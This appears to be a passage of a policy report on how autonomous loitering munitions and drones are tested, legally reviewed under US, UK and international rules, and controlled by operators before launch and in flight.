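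Testers can combine such evidence using Bayesian statistics, which the guidebook recommends. They start with what they have reason to believe and update it with each result. Suppose a detector has made no mistakes in 2,000 simulated encounters, and the testers judge ten simulated encounters to be worth one live trial. They start with the equivalent of 200 live trials and need 99 more to rule out a 1 per cent mistake rate. If they judge 100 simulated encounters to be worth one live trial, they need 279 more.

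The result then depends on how much a simulated run counts as evidence compared with a live one. Testers can justify that weighting by comparing simulated and live results, but only for conditions they have tried in both. If the simulator doesn't include tarpaulins, two million runs without a failure provide no evidence about how the aircraft would respond to one. The Department of Defense calls the difference between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap" and treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Patchett, Jump and Fisher took a similar view a decade earlier in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (2015). They thought it unlikely that an authority would ever certify a drone on virtual evidence, but valued simulation for identifying difficult areas so that testers did not waste flights on easy ones.

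Simulation also saves less time with some systems. Much of its value comes from running faster than real time, but some decision software works properly only at normal speed. A thousand hours of simulated flight would then take a thousand hours of computing, though testers could divide the work among many machines.

Engineering analysis can prove more than any number of trials when somebody can state exactly what the software must do. Patchett and colleagues favour formal verification, in which a computer program checks mathematically whether software always meets a written requirement. This works for a requirement such as "Never release a weapon outside this boundary", as long as the model of the drone and its position data are accurate. Nobody can define a civilian lorry in terms of pixels, so the method cannot verify "Never attack a civilian lorry". *Science of Safe AI* identifies the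 same obstacle, along with the difficulty of applying these methods to very large networks.

The guidebook accepts weaker evidence for software if a validated run-time monitor restrains it. This helps with geofences, but not with distinguishing launchers from lorries.

Experience in service comes from the real environment, so it avoids the reality gap. According to the guidebook, future autonomous systems will probably need testing after they enter service, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. But experience accumulates slowly. Fifty drones that each fly 600 hours a year would need 100 years to log three million hours. A crash could expose an over-optimistic calculation much sooner. If catastrophic failures happened once per million hours, the fleet would have only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one in its first year, so a single crash in that year would be good reason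 to doubt the figure.

Wrong targets are harder to count than crashes. A crashed drone fails to return, but one that destroys a timber lorry by mistake may return with the strike recorded as a success. *Science of Safe AI* describes this as a lack of "ground truth", meaning that a monitor has no correct answer to compare with the software's output. Suppose an air force carries out 300 strikes and receives no reports of a wrong target, but investigators have established what was hit in only 30 of them, chosen at random. All 30 hit the right target, but this would rule out only a mistake rate above about 10 per cent.

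There is also a moral difference between finding a mistake on a test range, where it may delay the testers by a morning, and finding it in service, where it may already have killed someone, such as a lorry driver. Service data is useful for continuing to check a weapon that already has strong evidence behind it, but the prospect of collecting that data doesn't justify fielding a weapon without such evidence.

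### What must be retested after a change

A test result applies only to a particular version of the software, with particular sensors, doing a particular job. This is a problem for learned software because developers update it often, and retraining can change any of a network's weights. A version that has learned to recognise tarpaulins may have become worse at recognising lorries in snow, so the 299 clean trials are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the old version.

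Testers do not have to begin again with the whole aircraft. They can rerun old tests to check that nothing has got worse, which engineers call regression testing, and concentrate new ones on whatever the change could affect. The manual requires test plans to say when and how often models are trained and what regression testing follows. It also names new sensors, new data and changing threats as reasons to re-evaluate a system in service. Applied to the drone over the wooded road, a sensible division might be:

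| Change | Evidence that can usually carry over | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|
| A fix to separate, conventional code | Target recognition, if its inputs stay the same | The changed code and everything that exchanges data with it |
| A retrained detector | Structure, engine and geofence | Recognition in all approved conditions, with images the developers have not seen |
| The same detector on a new computer | The record of how developers trained it | Speed, and whether it gives the same answers, especially in borderline cases |
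| A new camera | The geofence, if it does not use the camera | Recognition in all approved conditions, including with a dirty or damaged lens |
| A new region or type of target | Evidence about the drone's hardware, within its old flight limits | Recognition of local vehicles, and the expected share of false alarms |
| A new enemy decoy | Evidence about flight safety | Recognition of the decoy, and the limits set for attacks |

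The last two rows are the easiest to overlook, because nobody has altered the drone. Crews have always found new uses for weapons. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. They could adapt because people were making the decisions. An autonomous drone sent on a new kind of mission has only its existing training to rely on. The guidebook's example is a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite and is sent to a war where the enemy blocks the signals.

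Rerunning the old test images is not enough after retraining. If developers have seen the images that the previous version got wrong and trained its replacement on them, a perfect score is weak evidence of how the new version will perform on unfamiliar vehicles. The same problem arises once the contents of the secret set leak to the developers, so testers need a supply of new images for as long as the drone is in service. Software that keeps learning in flight is even harder to test, since the guidebook treats any test as describing the software only at that moment.

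The manual also calls for monitoring that detects "data drift", a growing difference between the data the system encounters in use and the data it was trained on. Monitoring might show, for example, that the detector is suddenly encountering a lot of snow. Commanders then need a way to respond quickly, and test organisations must support arrangements such as automatic alerts or a return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if that version was also trained without snow.

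### The office that checks the tests

The organisation that wants the drone is not the best placed to judge whether 300 images count as 300 independent trials or only ten. In the US, the armed services run most operational tests, but a Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees those of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983, and it reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

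In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that took the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 it was back up to 45 posts, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Its air warfare team fell from 14 posts to four, then rose to six.

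The remaining staff told GAO that they were overseeing more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that staff identified gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

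The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, since some programmes had been cancelled, merged or fully tested, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track acquisition route, which may be more worrying for new drones. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

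Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed weapons delivery, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. They may be right about ordinary equipment, because the services still run their own tests, and GAO reported a greater risk of undocumented faults but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But a second opinion matters more for learned software than for a wing, because it takes judgement to decide whether the trials were independent and whether the scenes resembled the next war, and a service in a hurry has an incentive to judge generously.

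Outsiders can now check less for themselves. Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Hegseth that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Terrill (2026) also reported the removal in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The reports were one of the few public sources of independent findings on how major American weapons performed in tests.

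Pentagon oversight of AI is also short of staff, and changes to weapons testing have been slow. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds as a design develops. The department fully accepted seven, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August that it had not yet acted on any of them.

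Governments outside the United States also face pressure to buy military AI quickly. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that governments need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, and should publish the error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols they expect. A government that demanded a wrong-target rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, would need the supplier to run at least 299 independent trials. It would also need its own staff who could check whether the supplier had run them all.

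## Legal and policy approval of autonomous weapon functions

Once testers have estimated how often a weapon picks the wrong target, someone has to decide whether the armed forces may use it. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials make this decision under Directive 3000.09. Many countries also have a treaty duty to check that a new weapon is lawful. Britain also has a directive on military AI, JSP 936. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons since 2014.

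Applying these rules to a single example, a loitering munition, makes them easier to compare. Its operator draws a four-by-five-kilometre box on a map, chooses "rocket launcher" from a list of targets and sets a 40-minute limit. The munition searches the box and dives onto the first vehicle that its software matches to a launcher. While the data link works, the operator can watch the video and cancel the attack. If an enemy jams the link, the munition continues and the operator can no longer cancel. If it finds no target within 40 minutes, it disarms itself and crashes.

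### Which American weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. It was the first major update since the original of 2012, according to Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, who led the group that drafted that original. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The directive makes certain officials approve them first. Four questions determine whether a weapon needs this senior review:

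1. Is it covered at all? The directive leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines, unguided bombs, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance with a laser or a wire.

2. Can it select and attack targets by itself in any mode? A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen is "semi-autonomous" and normally skips the senior review.

3. Does it only defend? A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is exempt if a sailor supervises it. Similar exemptions cover the defence of bases, vehicles and deployed drones, provided the targets are objects and not people.

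4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment? If so, it is exempt too.

The loitering munition needs the review even though an operator can cancel an attack, because it selects its own targets and is used to attack rather than defend.

The munition's makers could avoid the review by removing the autonomous mode, so that it attacked only vehicles the operator had picked from the video. They would also have to design it not to choose new targets after losing its link. The two versions may be hard to tell apart. Just Security argued in July 2026 that some American weapons capable of full autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous ones purely as a matter of policy. If this munition were fielded that way, its software could still attack on its own, and only an order would prevent a unit from letting it. The temptation to change that order would be greatest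 when jamming stopped the approved version from working.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies another gap. Software on a distant server may combine sensor data, choose a target and send it to a munition that only flies to the coordinates. If an operator forwards the target after two seconds, the munition is arguably semi-autonomous, although software chose the target. CSIS wants the directive to treat such software as a weapon system. This makes sense, because a timber lorry mistaken for a target is in the same danger whether the faulty recognition software is in the munition or on a server.

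### What the reviewers must see

The senior review happens twice, and all three officials must approve each time:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
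| Human judgement | A design that leaves room for it | Evidence that trained people can exercise it with the real controls |
| Time and area | A design that keeps attacks within the commander's limits | Evidence that the weapon does so |
| Testing | A credible plan | Results from realistic conditions |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The first approval matters because it comes before the Pentagon has spent most of the money. By the second approval, a service may have waited years for the weapon, and officials would find it much harder to refuse it.

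The evidence must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. For the loitering munition, developers would need to show that it stays inside its assigned area when satellite navigation fails, that it disarms after 40 minutes, and that camouflage and decoys do not fool it too often.

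The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong targets, so the reviewers decide how often is too often. They could accept one wrong target in 100 for one munition and insist on one in 1,000 for another. Some flexibility is sensible, because a mistake in an empty desert is less likely to kill a civilian than one near a town. But it also means a weapon can pass without anyone outside the review knowing what standard it met.

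If the software later changes, including through machine learning, testers must check again that it works as intended and has kept its safety features. A weapon derived from an approved one may also need a new review by senior officials if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those they approved.

A working group advises the three officials. Its members include representatives of the Pentagon's lawyers, its operational test office and its chief digital and AI officer. Because of the cuts to the test office and the unfilled posts in the AI officer's responsible-AI division, the reviewers may be getting less help than the directive provides for.

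Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and this working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Experts told the outlet that the revision had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. This could make reviews more thorough, but it could also speed up approvals. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected in 2023 that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop.

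### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 American paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of war and even between functions of the same weapon.

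Human judgement in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with care and in line with the law of war and their own rules. They do not have to control the weapon manually, but they must be taught what the autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and have controls that a trained operator can readily understand.

A commander could therefore meet the standard with the loitering munition without anybody looking at the vehicle it destroys. For example, a commander would exercise considerable judgement before launch by studying recent pictures of the search area, establishing that villagers have left, learning that tarpaulins confuse the software and limiting the search to 40 minutes. A commander who set the same size of search area around a busy market road, without asking about tarpaulins, would be using the same approved weapon with far less judgement.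 The senior reviewers can require training and suitable controls, but they will not be present when a commander chooses the search area.

Many other governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter, but its effect depends on how a government defines it. If a person must keep control until impact, the munition cannot complete an attack after losing its communications link. The two phrases permit much the same weapon if a person only has to set a target type, an area and a time limit.

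### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The procedure described here predates any update under that order, so a later version may differ in who reviews a weapon or what they must see.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies annual reviews by the speed of progress in AI, which is fair, since the 2023 text predates much of the software now on offer. But the administration also wants to move faster. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could weaken the rules that keep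 weapons within set areas and allow people to terminate their use. He asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgement.

Even under the 2023 text, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though the lawyers' check is a separate duty and still applies. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice must be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length. They also found a weakness in the requirement, because the department need not tell Congress if it later extends the waiver. A one-year exemption for the loitering munition could therefore become a three-year one without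 Congress being told.

Earlier acts already required the department to tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and to give it a report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. All these acts require the department to inform Congress, but not the public.

Some members of Congress want more than notices. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would put requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into law, so that a defence secretary could not remove them with a signature. In July both chambers were also working on rules for the 2027 defence act. The House draft would require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate draft was much more detailed but did not directly address waivers, and strict rules would protect few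 people if officials could still waive them whenever they wanted to use the weapon in a war.

The directive covers only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

Having a rule also does not guarantee that projects will follow it. In October 2026, GAO reported on the Pentagon's wider programme for responsible AI and found that AI weapons and other projects did not always adhere closely to the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition and seeing through camouflage. According to Oliverio, 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April, and the programme's working council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. These findings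 concern general AI guidelines, so they do not show that anyone skipped a senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### What lawyers check under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that are party to the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party, and the United States, which is not, reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

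Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon itself, as one does blinding lasers, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. A munition with an ordinary explosive warhead should pass both checks. They also ask whether forces can direct the weapon at a particular military target and limit its effects. This is much harder to answer for the loitering munition, because a commander aims it by choosing a type of vehicle, and its aim can be no more accurate than its software.

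They then have to consider the three main rules for attacks:

| Rule | What the attacker must do | What engineers can tell the lawyer | What depends on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military targets | How often the software mistakes each common civilian vehicle for a launcher, and in what conditions | Which vehicles are in the box |
| Proportionality | Not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | How accurately the munition strikes, and how far its blast and fragments reach | Who is near the launcher, and how much destroying it would help |
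| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel if a mistake becomes apparent | How clear the video is, how quickly a cancellation works, and what happens without a link | Whether a person could look first, or use another weapon |

The lawyer needs more than a single error rate, because the risk also depends on how many lorries pass through the search box. Suppose the software mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary lorries for the launcher, the launcher has already driven away, and 40 lorries pass through during the search. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the munition attacks a lorry is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. With only four lorries, it is about 4 per cent.

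A detector ten times better would also bring the risk with 40 lorries down to about 4 per cent. Developers would need nearly 3,000 trials without an error to prove it was that good. A commander could achieve the same reduction by choosing a quieter road. The lawyer therefore needs to know about expected traffic as well as the software, and could reasonably approve the munition on condition that commanders use it only where civilian vehicles are rare.

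The protocol does not specify an acceptable error rate. Lawyers could compare the munition with an alternative, but the result would depend heavily on which alternative they chose. An American paper of March 2018 argued that automated target identification could let weapons hit military targets with less risk to civilians. That is plausible if the alternative is to fire unguided rockets across the whole box, but less so if a crew could watch the road by video and wait for a clear view.

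If it is unclear whether an object that civilians normally use is serving a military purpose, the protocol also requires attackers to presume that it is not. Recognition software usually gives each vehicle a score. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if engineers have checked, in a place with a similar mix of traffic, that about eight in ten vehicles with that score are launchers. The lawyer and the engineers then have to agree on the score below which the munition must not attack a vehicle, because choosing it requires a legal judgement about how much doubt is allowed.

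Even an excellent legal review cannot approve each attack in advance, because lawyers carry it out months or years earlier and judge the weapon by its expected uses. They cannot know that a family will be sheltering beside the launcher when the attack takes place. The duty to cancel an attack is especially hard to meet once the munition is in flight. An operator who sees a school bus must cancel the attack but cannot do so if the link has failed, so the commander has to take that possibility into account before launch.

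Under existing law, the review covers the weapon, and commanders remain responsible for how they use it, as they are with artillery. Defenders of the law therefore see no gap. However, commanders can carry out those duties only if they know the lawyers' conditions and the engineers' error rates, and Article 36 does not require anyone to pass these on. It also does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot check whether the lawyers asked about traffic.

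### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is broader than the American directive because it covers nearly all military AI, from personnel software to weapons. It tells project teams to seek legal advice at the start, define the conditions in which the AI will work, and identify where military use will be harsher than the civilian use the product was designed for.

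Every project team must also follow five ethical principles. It must assess how the system will affect people, make clear who is responsible for it, ensure that the right people understand it, reduce unintended harm and bias, and show that the system is reliable and secure. If the AI in a system carries a "major" or higher risk, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get agreement at a suitable level.

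An ethical risk assessment of the loitering munition would have to include the people in the search box as well as the soldiers who launch the munition. The assessors might find, for example, that local farmers cover their lorries with the same green tarpaulins as the enemy. The project team could then collect more images, shorten the search or keep the munition out of farming districts at harvest time.

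The ministry publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system performs a task rather than on the task itself. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but considers it much more likely that a project can find an ethical way to deliver them. The ministry could therefore reach different decisions on two versions of the munition, one that searches a small area for 40 minutes and one that roams a province all day.

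British policy relies on "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can come at any stage of the system's life, including design and testing, so the policy does not require an operator to approve each attack. One advantage is that it recognises that the person who chooses the training images may influence the outcome more than an operator who has two seconds to press a button. The risk is that any weapon could count as having human involvement, because people built it. The Ministry of Defence partly addresses this by requiring that the involvement achieve control over the system's operation and effects, but it does not define how much control is enough.

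JSP 936 allows for many projects being unable to comply yet. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development. A project that cannot meet a requirement can tailor the rules, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. Tailoring is more honest than demanding paperwork for tests that do not exist. But an outsider who hears that the munition complies with JSP 936 cannot tell which requirements the project met and which it tailored.

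Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who submits an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements from 17 organisations, including the army, navy and air force. It describes responsible AI in the ministry as being at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills, data management and governance. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some officers relied on technical experts who helped them alongside their main jobs, and larger organisations needed dedicated teams.

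These officers make sure their organisation has suitable processes and ways to report serious risks upwards. They do not test or certify AI systems, and they are not responsible for how units use them. For the munition, the officer could confirm that somebody had assessed the tarpaulin problem, but would not decide whether the detector had solved it.

The UK Ministry of Defence also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. This is encouraging, but the ministry was assessing itself, and it published a summary instead of the statements. The summary is evidence that Britain has built the offices JSP 936 calls for. Because it gives no error rates or decisions for individual weapons, readers can learn very little from it about how well those offices judge a weapon.

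### Conditions in contracts

AI suppliers can also try to limit the use of their models in weapons. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon.

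The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal, in February and March, as unprecedented coercion of a leading technology firm. The June memorandum went further, ordering agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

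A model's developers may know its weaknesses better than anyone in the armed forces, and their refusal to sell it for a purpose it cannot safely serve resembles an engineer's refusal to approve a weak bridge. But voters did not choose the company's executives, who may not know what a mission requires and could change their minds in the middle of a war. A refusal has limited effect if a competitor will sell something similar. The loitering munition could also probably work with a much smaller network that its manufacturer trained itself.

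The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This benefits safety by helping to keep the software in service the same as the version that was tested. But it could also delay a supplier in fixing a dangerous fault, so the contract would need a quick way to approve urgent fixes.

Governments can use contracts to obtain evidence from suppliers. A buyer of the munition could demand the test images, the rate of wrong matches for each type of vehicle, and the right to run its own trials before paying. The buyer has the most leverage before it signs. Afterwards, the supplier may call the data a trade secret, and the armed forces may need the weapon too badly to cancel the purchase.

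### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block an agreement.

About 30 countries want a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. A larger group favours a two-part approach, which the International Committee of the Red Cross also supports. States would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict or control, and limit the rest by target, area, duration and human supervision. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Under this approach, the loitering munition might be legal, since it attacks only vehicles, within a small area and for a short time. The main dispute would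 be over its lack of human supervision when jammed.

The United States does not support a ban and prefers "appropriate" human judgement to a fixed standard of control. Britain accepts meaningful human control as national policy but has long argued that existing law is sufficient. Russia also rejects new binding rules. In 2022 China proposed banning a narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons, whose features include having no means of termination and learning on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. The munition would fall outside that class because it stops after 40 minutes and does not learn in flight.

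A government can support limits on autonomous weapons while defining them in a way that excludes its own. The broad American-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, has a similar weakness because it is not legally binding.

In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft text from the talks was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The draft set a standard of human judgement and control suited to the context, along with practical limits on targets, area and duration. The statement was important because these states were willing to negotiate from a compromise the whole group had discussed. It did not commit the major military powers outside the 42, whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

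The group's mandate was to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any protocol adopted there could not enter into force until six months after 20 states had accepted it, and it would bind only the states that accept it. The loitering munition therefore faces no new UN treaty limits in December 2026, but the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply to it.

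### The same munition under each set of rules

| Rules | What someone must show | Who decides | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | The munition keeps to its box and time limit, works against a resourceful enemy, and leaves room for appropriate human judgement | Three senior officials, twice, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | The policy, and whatever Congress releases from the reports it receives |
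| Article 36 | Forces can direct it at launchers and limit its effects in its expected uses | The state's own lawyers | The treaty, but usually not the review |
| JSP 936 | It meets the five principles, or the project has managed the risk of falling short | The project's risk owners and their superiors | The policy, and a general summary of progress |
| Supplier's terms | The buyer is using the software as the contract allows | The company and the buyer | Whatever either of them discloses |
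| Proposed UN rules | Nothing yet | Each state, if it joins | Drafts and national statements |

The officials in the first three rows could all work conscientiously and still approve a munition that destroys a timber lorry. If they refused a bad one, the public would probably never hear about it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether these reviews are strict.

Governments have a good reason for some of this secrecy. If they published every condition in which the detector fails, an enemy would know how to hide a launcher. But they could publish how many weapons they have reviewed, rejected and exempted, and whether independent testers supplied the evidence. They could also publish the highest rate of wrong targets they will accept without revealing which tarpaulins hide a launcher from the detector.

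## What an operator can control before launch and in flight

Even strict reviewers approve a weapon only for a range of uses. Before each flight, a commander and an operator still have to decide where the drone may search, what it may attack and when it must stop. Most limits set before launch still work under jamming, but jamming mostly prevents control during the flight unless a cable connects the drone to its operator.

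The loitering munition in this example searches a four-by-five-kilometre box for a rocket launcher for up to 40 minutes, flying at an assumed 40 metres per second. Its operator can choose whether it needs approval before attacking or attacks unless somebody cancels.

### Before launch

| Limit | Information the operator needs | What carries it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | What is in the area, and what the software confuses with a launcher | Camera and recognition software | The software matches a timber lorry or a decoy |
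| Area | Where civilians and friendly troops are | Navigation system and geofence monitor | The munition calculates its position wrongly and leaves the box |
| Time | How soon the latest pictures of the area will be out of date | On-board clock | People move in before the time runs out |
| Altitude | Height of the ground, cloud and other air traffic | Altimeter and flight computer | The munition flies too high for a clear image or too low to clear a hill |
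| Number of attacks | How many launchers to expect | A counter, or the munition's single warhead | The one permitted attack hits the wrong vehicle |
| Conditions for aborting | What would make the attack unlawful or pointless | Sensors, and software that checks each condition | No sensor can detect the condition |

The area and time limits depend on each other. A recent picture may show nobody near the road, but a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 3.6 km in 40 minutes, almost the width of the box. A five-minute limit reduces that to 450 metres. A car could still drive across the box in five minutes, so a short search protects people better on a footpath than on a main road.

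Altitude affects target recognition as well as flight. At twice the distance, a vehicle spans half as many pixels, so a munition flying high enough to clear hills may capture too little detail to tell a launcher from a lorry.

Some abort conditions are easy to implement. For example, a receiver can usually detect that it has lost satellite navigation. But aborting whenever people are near the target requires software that recognises people, including those inside a house or under a tarpaulin, and that software can make mistakes just as the target recognition software can.

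Someone must also enter the limits correctly. NATO's guidance on STANAG 4671, written for reusable drones, calls for checks that compare the crew's entries with what the drone can do. These checks would catch an altitude the drone can't reach, but they would miss a box drawn around the wrong village, because it is still a valid entry. The US Navy is testing software called CAMP that converts human mission plans into instructions for autonomous aircraft, according to AirPro News' *U.S. Navy Tests CAMP Autonomous Mission Planning Software* (2026). It could prevent typing mistakes, but officers would need a way to check that the instructions matched their plan.

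Jamming the data link doesn't affect any of these limits, because the munition stores them on board. Jamming or faking satellite signals is more serious because it undermines the area limit. Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI-equipped drones can find their position by comparing camera images of roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). This probably works less well in fog or over snow.

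### In flight

| Control | Information the operator needs | What carries it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | Where the camera is pointing and how old the picture is | Camera and video link | The picture freezes, blurs or shows too little of the surroundings |
| Approving a target | A clear image, and who is nearby | Command link and weapon controls | The scene changes, or the software switches to another vehicle |
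| Redirecting | Where to send the munition, and how much fuel it has | Command link and flight computer | The command arrives late, or the munition can't fly that far |
| Aborting | A reason to stop, early enough to act on it | Command link, and software that breaks off the attack | The command arrives too late or not at all |

All four controls need a working link, but they don't always fail together. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* reports that jamming of control links in Ukraine has not stopped small drones from flying, but that video remains an acute weakness for both sides. An operator who has lost only the video could still send an abort command, but might not see the school bus that made it necessary.

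The airworthiness code also sets weaker requirements for the video link than for the command link. NATO requires that no single failure of the command link could have hazardous consequences, but the code does not require engineers to assess a separate video link if it has no effect on flight safety. An operator could therefore approve targets through a link that no airworthiness engineer has checked.

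As on the wooded road, jamming prevents an attack that needs an operator's approval, but it can let the attack proceed if the munition is set to strike unless someone cancels. Requiring approval therefore still protects bystanders when the operator can no longer communicate with the munition.

An approval can also become out of date. The operator approves a target on the screen at one moment, and the software then has to keep following the same vehicle. If a launcher passes behind trees and a lorry comes out the other side, the munition may attack the lorry even though the operator approved only the launcher.

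Aborting an attack leaves an armed drone in the air. A reusable drone can fly home, but a munition built for a single flight may have no way to land safely. Its designers have to provide a way to make the warhead safe, and its operator needs to know where it can crash without hurting anyone.

### When the link fails

NATO requires drones certified under STANAG 4671 to have an approved lost-link strategy. The drone must try to reconnect by itself, and the crew must get an alarm they can see and hear. The control station should also predict the drone's position from its flight plan and show it on a map. That prediction would be much less useful if the drone were choosing its own route.

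The code doesn't cover one-way munitions, but their designers face the same five options:

| Response | What the drone does | Main danger without a weapon | What a weapon adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies a stored route home | Crossing a town or other air traffic | Explosives pass over the same people |
| Hold | Circles a chosen point while trying to reconnect | Running out of fuel | An armed drone stays over one place |
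| Land | Goes to a chosen site | Somebody may be there | Somebody may find the weapon |
| End the flight | Comes down at once, perhaps by parachute | Hitting whatever is below | The warhead may explode |
| Continue | Carries on with the mission | A collision or crash | An attack that nobody can stop |

A weapon can make an accident worse when a drone returns, holds, lands or ends its flight. If an armed drone continues its mission instead, it may target and attack something its operator would have spared. A surveillance drone that continues may fly into something, but its camera can at most take unwanted pictures.

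Designers can let a drone continue its route while blocking its weapon until the link returns. Australia's aviation authority already asks that weapons enter a predetermined safe state when the link is lost. But an enemy can then protect a launcher with a jammer, so an army that faces heavy jamming will be tempted to let its drones continue their attacks without the link.

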